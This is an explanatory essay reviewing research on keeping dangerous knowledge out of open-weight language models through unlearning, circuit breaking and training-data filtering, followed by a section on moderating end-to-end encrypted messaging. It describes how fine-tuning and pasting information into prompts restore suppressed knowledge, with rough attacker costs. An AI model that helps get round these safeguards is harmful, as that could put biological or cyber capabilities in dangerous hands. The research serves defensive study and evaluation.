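Tamper-resistant training is meant to stop an attacker from restoring dangerous knowledge. If the knowledge were completely gone, an attacker would have to teach the model the subject from scratch. In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge. The goal is to remove that knowledge completely without repeating the original training.

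A model can stop showing knowledge for three reasons. Suppose a model used to give 1948 as the year the World Health Organization was founded, but after extra training it no longer gives a useful answer. It may be refusing to answer, it may be unable to retrieve the date because the training disrupted the calculation that produced it, or the date may no longer be in the weights. These cases look much the same to a user, but an attacker who has the weights may be able to undo a refusal or a blocked retrieval with a small change. If the date is gone from the weights, the attacker has to supply it.

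*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal by what the weights still reveal. Suppose a model has learned the year an organisation was founded. If that year had been 1949 instead, the model would have learned 1949, and its weights would be slightly different. Unlearning has removed the fact only if nobody could tell from the resulting weights which year was correct. In symbols, *I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0, where *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning, *Y* is the correct answer, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

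### Measuring dangerous knowledge with harmless questions

Researchers often test unlearning with WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark used in the tampering tests above. A public test of dangerous facts would give those facts to attackers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore covers proxy knowledge, which leads up to the dangerous facts, is closely related to them or forms one part of them. In computer security, for example, the questions cover separate components of an attack. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team dropped any that an expert considered sensitive. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop.

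To score a model, Li and colleagues check which of the letters A to D it rates as the most likely answer. A model that would decline to answer in conversation still gets a score, so the test can detect some knowledge that a refusal would hide. But it can't distinguish knowledge the model can't retrieve from knowledge it doesn't have, since either can lower the score to the 25% expected from guessing.

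A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative, because a model without the background knowledge probably can't help much. But a low score may depend on how researchers ask the questions. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work on a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model revealed some of the supposedly forgotten information when researchers changed the format of the questions.

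Multiple-choice tests can also overstate knowledge, because the wording of the options may give away the answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) prepared one subset of the biosecurity questions that is less open to such shortcuts and another in fill-in-the-blank form.

### How RMU disrupts a subject

Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the activations from the layer before into new ones. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations at one layer when it reads hazardous text, and to keep its old activations when it reads ordinary text. The training minimises the sum of two penalties:

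average of |*h*′(*x*) − *c* × *u*|² + α × average of |*h*′(*y*) − *h*(*y*)|²

Here *x* is hazardous text and *y* is ordinary text. The original model's activations are *h*, and the activations of the model being trained are *h*′. The direction *u* is chosen at random and then fixed. *c* sets how far to push the activations in that direction, and α sets how much weight preserving ordinary ability gets.

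Suppose a layer had only two activations and a hazardous sentence originally produced (1, 2). If *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, the first penalty pushes the activations towards (6, 8). It pushes the activations for every other hazardous sentence towards the same point, so later layers receive large numbers that carry little information about the sentence.

For biology, the hazardous text came from research papers that the team had used to write the questions, but RMU did not train on the questions themselves. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues applied the method to three open-weight models, with these results before and after unlearning:

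| Model | Biosecurity | Computer security | General knowledge | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. One of them left the biosecurity score at 59.5% but reduced the conversation score to 1.00.

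General knowledge fell only slightly, but knowledge of neighbouring subjects fell much more. RMU preserved college biology and computer science but removed introductory virology and computer security along with the targeted knowledge. Li and colleagues explain that the Wikipedia text could not specify exactly which knowledge RMU should keep. They had collected harmless biology and security texts to do this, but RMU worked better without them, because the model tended to relearn the targeted knowledge from texts so close to it.

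Attackers and defenders can use the same knowledge, especially in computer security. Li and colleagues did not attempt to unlearn chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the lost ability. They suggest giving most users the unlearned model and letting approved virologists and security professionals use the original through a hosted service. A developer could do the same with open weights by publishing only the unlearned version, provided that nobody could easily restore the removed knowledge.

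Li and colleagues found some evidence that RMU did more than hide knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the unlearned models' activations, but the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. They also searched automatically for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer two hazardous questions. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, but the unlearned one still produced gibberish after 2,500. This is encouraging for hosted models, whose users can't normally change the weights. But RMU alters only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

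### How circuit breaking differs

Zou, Phan and colleagues built on RMU to develop circuit breaking in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). This method also disrupts activations, but mainly to stop a model from completing harmful answers, whether or not the facts remain in its weights. Zou and colleagues therefore trained models on many kinds of harmful answers, whereas RMU used documents about a hazardous subject. If a prompt gets past the model's refusals and the model begins a harmful answer, its activations should change so much that it cannot continue usefully.

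RMU pushes activations towards a fixed point, whereas circuit breaking only turns them away from their original direction. Circuit breaking penalises the cosine similarity between the old and new activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example with two activations, (1, 2) could become (2, −1), because 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, but many other pairs would work equally well. As in RMU, a second penalty keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their old values.

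Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct in ten settings, one with plain harmful requests and nine with attacks on the prompt or activations. Circuit breaking reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's conversation score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00, but it refused 6.2% of a sample of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%.

None of the ten settings involved fine-tuning, the attack that matters most for published weights. O'Brien and colleagues later applied circuit breaking to biology texts as a baseline for their own method, because earlier comparisons had found circuit breaking unusually resistant to tampering. Even so, they wrote that existing safeguards withstand at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

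### Do the facts come back?

A relearning test retrains a model after unlearning to see whether the knowledge returns. Many such tests retrain the model on the same facts that they later ask about, so a good score may only show that the model has learned the facts again. Deeb and Roger avoided this by retraining on some facts and testing others:

1. Collect facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
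2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on 628 of the facts.
4. Test it on 157 others that were not part of the retraining.

If the model can answer the held-out questions, the answers must already have been in its weights, because the retraining data did not include them.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. These were RMU, training on incorrect answers, and gradient difference, which makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text while preserving its predictions on other text. Deeb and Roger considered versions that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on material they were meant to keep. They then retrained each model for up to six passes through the 628 facts and compared it with the original model after the same retraining:

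recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts ÷ original model's accuracy on them

For every method, the recovery rate was at least 88% on historical dates, general knowledge and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 62%. Guessing inflates the rate somewhat, because a model that knew nothing would still score 25%, which in this example is a recovery rate of 36%. Measured only by accuracy above chance, the recovery rate in this example would be about 81%.

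The most likely explanation is that unlearning had taught the model a general habit of not producing this kind of fact, and that retraining on some of the facts weakened the habit, which made the others available too. To check that their test did not teach the model the held-out facts, Deeb and Roger used random birthdays for invented people. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after training on the rest.

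Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, retraining still brought back much of its knowledge of historical dates. They also recovered most of the accuracy lost by the unlearned Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had released. The classifiers in the original study probably missed the knowledge because they read activations, which RMU scrambles, while the facts remained in the weights.

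The results were different for knowledge added by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught Llama 3 the invented birthdays and then used unlearning methods to remove them. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers, not far above chance, but it was still high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model more superficially than pretraining does, which makes its effects easier to reverse. Tests that add facts by fine-tuning and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it would be on dangerous knowledge from pretraining.

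A low recovery rate would not prove that the facts had been removed, because a model might hide each one separately. To check whether their test could detect more selective hiding, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide some birthdays while still recalling others. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back up to 83%. The test also requires independent facts, so it cannot measure the removal of a skill such as programming. The evidence that unlearning only hides knowledge is therefore stronger for facts about biology than for the ability to attack computer systems.

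These results undermine the plan to publish the weights of an unlearned model and restrict access to the original. An attacker who knows a few hundred of the missing facts may be able to recover many more from the published version, while a virology student who uses it unmodified gets worse answers than the original would give.

### Do newer methods do better?

Some recent papers still measure unlearning mainly by how far it lowers scores on multiple-choice tests. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents a method that lowers biosecurity and computer-security scores further than RMU on Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B, with slightly higher general knowledge scores. The method is more precise, but lower multiple-choice accuracy does not show that the facts have been removed from the weights.

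In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show that a model can keep knowledge that its outputs no longer reveal. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on English and Korean text, and an identical one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost the same in both languages. When they retrained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster because it had kept some of its Korean.

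Training a model from random weights to imitate the English-only model worked better. The resulting model was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model itself. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make cheaper versions of large models. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so it doesn't pick up most of the knowledge hidden in the old weights.

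In practice, a developer would not have a model completely free of the dangerous knowledge to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model, then trained a fresh one to imitate the result. They tested this by removing Korean, and by removing multiplication and division from a model of 300 million weights. The fresh models were much slower to relearn the missing abilities than models that had only gone through unlearning, and some took nearly as long as models that had never learned them.

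The result depends on how well the first model has unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, the model was supposed to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. After the version of RMU tested, it had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and 62% on addition and subtraction. Another method left 1.3% and 80%, and the fresh model trained to imitate that one was more resistant.

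Training a fresh model also takes about as many steps as the original training. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of starting again:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

They then train the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. A larger α erases more hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted material, with 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining required. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

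Results on more realistic knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, then tried to restore its WMDP knowledge with seven kinds of retraining. UNDO made the model more resistant to retraining than unlearning alone did, but the model's general knowledge score was 4.88% lower on average. Some rival methods offered a similar balance between resistance and ordinary ability.

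They think the main reason is too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. A large developer could use much more. But dangerous biology is also harder to isolate than Korean. When Lee and colleagues used the standard WMDP texts, they suspected that some unlearning methods were relying on superficial differences between the hazardous and harmless documents, so they rewrote both sets as questions and answers. More computing would help with the repair, but developers would still have to decide which parts of biology to remove.

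## Can a model be kept from learning dangerous knowledge?

Developers can also use data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data before training begins. The model never learns the material, so an attacker can't recover it from the model and would have to find it elsewhere and teach the model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested how hard that would be. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the government-run UK AI Security Institute, and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on the same text with documents about dangerous areas of biology removed.

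### Finding the documents to remove

A modern training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, so checking each one carefully would be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues designed a two-stage filter. First, a simple program searches every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". The researchers made the list by having a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 documents about the subjects in WMDP, the proxy benchmark described earlier. In the main training data, 91.58% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking.

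In the second stage, a small classifier scores how likely each flagged document is to contain biothreat-related material. Documents that use the listed words in a harmless context can then be kept. The classifier runs only on flagged documents, so it used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train a model.

The strictest version, the strong filter, skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a short final stage, which uses more instructional and specialised text. A weaker filter worked the same way in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. The classifier therefore classified as harmless nearly half of what the strong filter discarded in the final stage. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much because they were more worried about missing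 dangerous material.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The filtered models trained on some documents twice to reach the same total. The researchers stopped training once the models could score 50% on the public biosecurity questions, and used their remaining computing power for filtering experiments. The models are therefore weaker than commercial models of the same size, and they were not trained to hold a conversation.

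### How well the filtered models held up

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original biosecurity questions, so O'Brien and colleagues relied on their two stricter versions. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the fill-in-the-blank version. The multiple-choice version left out questions that three other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models scored lower on it than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it handles harmful text. The researchers found no overall loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

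The filtered models differed most from the others when retrained. The researchers fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, and report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards. Filtering also withstood harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which soon undid circuit breaking. Ordinary businesses could therefore adapt a filtered model without accidentally restoring the removed knowledge.

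*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiment as showing that it takes up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance. "Resisted" therefore does not mean that 10,000 steps had no effect. The figure is a rough estimate of how much retraining is needed to restore the knowledge, and retraining could go on for longer.

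Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) also challenged the result directly in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They retrained the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released, found that the filtered one learned nearly as fast as the unfiltered one, and concluded that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. They ran only three short tests for each setting, and the filtered model still did somewhat worse on questions outside its retraining data. Even so, the tenfold advantage now looks less certain than it did in 2025.

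O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model falsehoods. They had another language model rewrite the biology papers, once with subtle errors and once with obvious ones, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. The false documents gave no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess.

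### What would it cost to put the knowledge back?

The retraining took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. O'Brien and colleagues do not make clear whether this covers one run or all four. Maiwald and colleagues assume that it covers all four and that an H200 costs $5 an hour to rent, which gives about $50 a run. If it covers only one, that run would cost about $170 at the same price. The model relearned from about 0.06% as much text as it had originally trained on.

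O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the equipment and skill to run thousands, and the extra steps cost little. They expect the main obstacle to be getting the training text. Based on what WMDP cost to develop, they estimate that collecting good text for retraining could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help.

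That estimate could be too high or too low. Much of the WMDP budget presumably paid for writing and checking questions, which an attacker would not need. But its documents are a fairly harmless stand-in for the truly dangerous material, which someone without training in biology might be unable to find or verify. O'Brien and colleagues say researchers don't yet understand how the effort spent on such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

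Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, whose training data is freely available. These models learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Their developers usually publish the weights, and some already filter the training data. The makers of ESM3-open, for example, left out a large set of viral proteins. To measure how much protection such filtering gives, Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, both with and without viral proteins in the training data.

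Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Retraining on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, for less than $80 even on the largest model. Restoring the largest model took about three to six times as much computing as restoring one with 650 million weights, so the cost might become an obstacle for much larger models.

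The researchers left out the cost of finding the sequences because most are in public databases. Their result supports O'Brien and colleagues' view that the data is the main obstacle, but also means filtering offers little protection where the data is easy to get. They suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data as well. Filtering could then work better, because training on some families of viruses did not make the models good at others.

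Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a model. Those attackers could still download one that someone else had fine-tuned.

### Giving the model the missing information

Filtering removes certain facts from a model's training data, but the model can still use those facts if a user pastes a research paper containing them into the prompt or connects the model to a search engine.

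To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking helped, because it disrupts how a model handles the subject wherever the information comes from. But no combination of defences held up when a model was both retrained and given the information.

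| Test | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long retraining on biothreat-related text | Held longest | Failed much sooner | Held about as well as filtering alone |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Failed | Held | Held |
| Retraining and supplied answer together | Failed | Failed | Failed |

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can give a model a search tool can also use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. This is convincing for the kind of question they tested, where the answer sits in a single paragraph, but less so for a project that requires finding, understanding and combining many papers. A non-expert with a search engine may not manage that, but a capable model might. Their test cannot measure how much a filtered model would help with such work, because anyone who had the summary could answer the questions.

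The same weakness could be useful in a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of restricted knowledge only for trusted users. Virologists would get useful answers, while other users would get a model that doesn't know the subject. A developer cannot enforce this restriction with published weights, because users can connect any database they like.

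### Filtering at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have begun to filter their training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic. They used a classifier to find and remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. The models kept their useful abilities, while their accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to guessing, fell by 33%.

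If that figure means a third of the margin over guessing, a model that scored 55% on a test where guessing scores 25% would score about 45% after filtering. That drop is much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where scores fell to near guessing. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because the studies filtered out different subjects and used different tests.

The evidence on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, is less favourable. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues, who tested how dangerous retraining could make the model, found an implementation of filtering to be ineffective. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that success may depend on the details of the filter. They cannot say which details, because developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to find it.

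*Deep Ignorance* offers one possible explanation. Its strong filter discarded about one document in twelve, including many harmless scientific ones. A company that competes on how well its models understand science would probably hesitate to lose that much data, and a weaker filter leaves more dangerous material in the training data.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists the choice of training data as one of the two most important techniques for making open-weight models safer. That ranking is the best guess of the institute's technical staff, some of whom worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so it isn't independent support. The institute also points out that companies' filtering methods and their effectiveness are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company that says it filtered its data did so as thoroughly as *Deep Ignorance*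 did.

### Does filtering work on larger models?

Larger models might need only a few leftover examples to learn a subject. In an early example, Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on English documents, and it learned some French from phrases quoted in them. A filter that judges whole documents would miss such phrases unless it also discarded a lot of English text.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. Their classifier marks the medical words and phrases in each document. They then either skip training the model to predict those words or replace them with a placeholder, and train it normally on the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have any dangerous abilities worth measuring.

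Filtering became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training computation to match the token-filtered model on medical text. It needed about 1/30 to match a model trained with whole documents removed. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model incorrectly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

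Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. They suggest that a small model mostly learns how language works in general, which it can do from any text, while a larger model also learns field-specific knowledge, which it can't get from text about other fields.

The evidence conflicts on how model size affects resistance to retraining. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training, although resistance fell more slowly with size for filtering than for RMU, the unlearning method. Maiwald and colleagues found the reverse in protein models, where larger models needed more retraining relative to their original training.

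The advantage over unlearning also varies. At 1.8 billion weights, a model with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as much retraining text as one treated with RMU. A model with whole documents removed, which is closer to what O'Brien and colleagues did, needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

Developers may be able to raise these figures. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text but interrupted the training with steps that made the models worse at predicting medical text. Retraining a model with 1 billion weights to match an unfiltered one on medical papers then took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone.

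None of these 2026 studies used a model as large as the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, and leading open-weight models are many times larger than those. Roland and colleagues say they have not checked whether their trend continues at that scale. A proper test would be expensive, because researchers would have to train each model from scratch at least twice, with and without the filtered material.

### Mislabelled data and removable modules

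A filter can remove only what it detects. Roland and colleagues tested this by labelling half of their training data and treating the rest as harmless. The filtered model then did as well on the restricted subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training, so the filter had very little effect. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic. They found that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold for removal, but this removes more harmless text and needs a lot of training to work.

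Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, works better when labels are missing. It adds a small module to the model for each restricted subject and stores most of what the model learns from labelled text on that subject there. The developer can later delete the module and the knowledge with it. Once a module has begun to specialise, it also seems to learn from unlabelled text on the same subject. With half the labels missing, deleting the modules left the model at the level an unfiltered model reaches after 60% of its training.

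GRAM also produces two models from a single training run, so a developer could publish the version without the modules and keep the complete one for approved scientists. When Roland and colleagues briefly retrained models with the modules deleted, the models resisted relearning the dangerous knowledge about as well as filtered models did. The researchers expect a longer attack to recover some of that knowledge from either kind of model.

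### Which abilities can a filter remove?

Filtering has worked much better on scientific knowledge than on bad behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues (2025) combined a filter for unsafe web text with three other steps, including rewriting unsafe text as safer narratives and adding examples of refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of one of the resulting filtered models and found that these variants did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

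O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works better against dangerous facts than against harmful behavior because of what a model needs to learn for each. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in only a few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. A model needs no precise knowledge to write abuse or agree to a harmful request. Rathi and Radford add that a model also learns the words used in toxic text from other contexts. An insult consists mostly of ordinary words, which no filter can remove.

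A model that knows nothing about a subject because of filtering may not recognise when to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

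Rathi and Radford think the first model had learned to refuse whenever the words were unfamiliar. If so, it would struggle to tell one unfamiliar subject from another. Further tests showed that filtered models did have trouble distinguishing texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease. A developer who filters out both subjects could not easily teach the model to discuss one and refuse the other.

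Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering an entire area of science out of the training data can create a durable safeguard, but that filtering out a narrower topic does not. Removing the whole area makes the model less useful to people who need that knowledge for other work, such as vaccine researchers.

Computer security may be the hardest case, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Roland and colleagues included research papers on computer security in the material they removed, and their models became worse at predicting text on the removed subjects. But this doesn't show that the models became worse at breaking into computers, and they still learned from a large collection of ordinary code. A filter strict enough to remove the skill of attacking software might have to remove much of programming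 too. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to cleanly separate harmful and useful abilities that overlap this much.

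## What can be done outside the message and the model?

A messaging company that cannot read messages can still act on what recipients report and on how people use their accounts. Once a model's weights are public, a website can stop hosting them, and a laboratory supplier can refuse to sell someone the materials needed to follow the model's advice. These measures do not depend on scanning phones or building safeguards into weights, so they can limit the damage when either fails.

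### How a recipient can prove what someone sent

On an ordinary platform, a moderator who receives a complaint can look up the message. On an end-to-end encrypted service, the moderator has only the copy that came with the complaint, and the person complaining could have invented it. Facebook's answer, which it introduced for encrypted chats in 2016, is message franking. Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart (2017), in *Message Franking via Committing Authenticated Encryption*, began the formal study of the method. Like the protocols for checking hash lists, franking relies on a commitment, which here fixes a message's content without revealing it. If Alice sends Bob a message, franking works like this:

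1. Alice's phone picks a random key *k* and computes a commitment *c* from *k* and the message *m*. It encrypts *m* and *k* for Bob and attaches *c* where the server can see it.
2. The server computes a tag *t* from *c* and details such as the sender and the time, using a secret key that only the company holds. It passes everything on to Bob's phone.
3. Bob's phone decrypts the message and checks that *m* and *k* fit *c*. If they do not, the phone rejects the message.
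4. If Bob reports the message, his phone sends *m*, *k*, *c* and *t* to the company, which checks that the tag is its own and that the message fits the commitment.

The random key keeps the company from guessing the message. If *c* were a hash of the message alone, the company could hash common messages such as "yes" or "I'm home" and see which one matched.

Only the company can make a valid tag, so the tag shows that its server carried *c* from Alice's account. Bob cannot substitute a different message, because finding a second one that fits the same commitment is infeasible. Alice should also be unable to send anything that Bob can read but not report. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) notes that a flaw in Facebook's first design let a malicious sender send an image that the recipient saw but could not report.

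A valid report proves that Alice's account sent those words to Bob, but not that Alice was holding the phone. A moderator still has to decide whether the message broke any rules. The proof can also protect Bob. Kamara and colleagues point out that someone who reports an illegal image can show that they received it and did not create the illegal content in the conversation.

Franking removes some deniability. In the protocol that Signal and WhatsApp use, Bob can be sure that a message came from Alice but cannot prove it to anyone else. The protocol's designers wanted this because it makes a private conversation harder to use against the people in it. Franking lets Bob prove to the company what Alice sent, but Scheffler and Mayer explain that he cannot prove it to outsiders who lack the company's key. In 2021, Kamara and colleagues gave WhatsApp and Signal as examples of services without franking.

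A single message can also mislead. Suppose Alice sends Bob a joke, then writes that she has lost her job, and Bob replies "Hilarious!" If she leaves the joke out of her report, Bob seems to be mocking her. Even with all three messages and their times, a moderator cannot tell whether the bad news had reached Bob's phone when he replied.

Namavari and Ristenpart propose that the server count the messages each person in a conversation has sent and received, and include the current counts in every tag. If Bob's count of received messages stood at one when he replied, only the joke had arrived. A gap in the counts shows that the reporter left something out, without revealing what. Alice could also include her own messages in a report, which earlier designs did not allow. The server would need to store only four numbers for a conversation between two people. The counts would still not show whether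 someone had read the messages that reached their phone.

### When nobody in the conversation objects

However good the proof is, somebody has to decide to report. Levy and Robinson distinguish seven kinds of child abuse case, and only two usually involve a person with a reason to report. In one, a shocking image spreads among people with no sexual interest in children. The other is grooming, although the child may be too ashamed or frightened to report it. In four more, all the users are offenders, who share images, talk in pairs, talk in groups or pay to watch abuse live. In the last, two young people exchange pictures voluntarily, and neither is likely to complain unless something goes wrong later.

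Scanning does not fully solve this problem either. Scheffler and Mayer observe that no detection system can stop a sender and a recipient who cooperate and have enough technical skill, because they can encrypt their material before the app handles it. Scheffler and Mayer suspect that most offenders would not bother, but know of no research on the question. A large group is easier to expose than a pair, because one member who changes sides or an undercover officer can report everything they receive.

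Some researchers have tried to make each report more informative. Kamara and colleagues describe a tracing system in which one report of a forwarded message lets the company find the other people who passed it along. A report from someone a thousand steps down the chain could expose the 999 people before them, some of whom may have forwarded the message to warn others. A narrower version would reveal only the original sender, and rules that India adopted in 2021 require large services to be able to do this. Kamara and colleagues conclude that both versions break the promise of end-to-end encryption because, unlike ordinary franking, they let the company learn about messages that no participant in those conversations chose to disclose.

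### What a service can see without opening messages

Encryption covers people's messages, but not everything around them. According to WhatsApp's *Privacy Policy*, the company can see profile pictures, the short "about" text on a profile, and the names and descriptions of groups. It can therefore check a profile picture on its own server, as an ordinary platform would, without scanning anyone's phone. Kamara and colleagues cite a 2021 statement by WhatsApp that it used such methods to ban more than 300,000 accounts a month on suspicion of sharing CSAM. Some offenders evidently advertise what they are doing, but more careful ones can choose a dull name and a harmless picture.

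Behaviour is harder to disguise, at least for people who contact many others. In an example from Levy and Robinson, a new account approaches many users who appear to be children, and most of them turn it down. The account may belong to someone looking for a child to groom, or to a spammer. The company does not need to know which if it is willing to close the account quickly. Meta, which owns Messenger and WhatsApp, says in *Connect with confidence* that it uses machine learning to find and disable accounts that interact inappropriately with children.

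WhatsApp publishes monthly figures on bans in India. It banned 5,470,958 accounts there in April 2026, according to Republic World's *WhatsApp’s Crackdown Intensifies* (2026). NDTV's *WhatsApp Suspends Over 9.8 Million Accounts In India In June* gives a fuller breakdown of an earlier month. WhatsApp banned about 1.98 million of the more than 9.8 million accounts, or a fifth, before any user had complained. It received 23,596 complaints through its formal grievance process that month, so most of the other bans presumably followed reports or blocks inside the app. Of the formal complaints, 16,069 were appeals against bans, and WhatsApp took action on 756 of them.

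These totals cover spam, scams and every other kind of misuse, so they don't measure how much child abuse WhatsApp stops. They also count accounts, and a banned user may return with another phone number. A more useful figure would be the number of cases in which police received evidence they could act on. Even the number of reports to NCMEC is hard to compare. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 2.6 million for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the last quarter of 2025, a total that excludes WhatsApp.

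This approach suits scams better, because they need many accounts and many victims. B360's *WhatsApp takes down 6.8m accounts linked to criminal scam centres, Meta says* (2025) reported that WhatsApp removed those accounts in the first half of 2025. But scammers know that each company sees only its own service. A local newspaper report, The Signal's *Meta bans nearly 7 million WhatsApp accounts* (2025), described a case in which scammers used ChatGPT to write texts that led people to WhatsApp, moved them on to Telegram, offered them money for liking TikTok videos and then asked for deposits in cryptocurrency. Meta worked with OpenAI to disrupt such scams, and neither company could have seen the whole operation alone.

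Levy and Robinson think metadata is of severely limited use against most kinds of child abuse, except possibly images that go viral. Their main objection is that police need much stronger grounds to search a home or arrest someone than a company needs to close an account for suspicious-looking behaviour. A tip that software has flagged someone as suspicious, with no message or picture attached, would almost certainly not be enough for either. Closing the account might then protect the next child the person would have approached on that service, but the person could still try another service.

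### What companies say works

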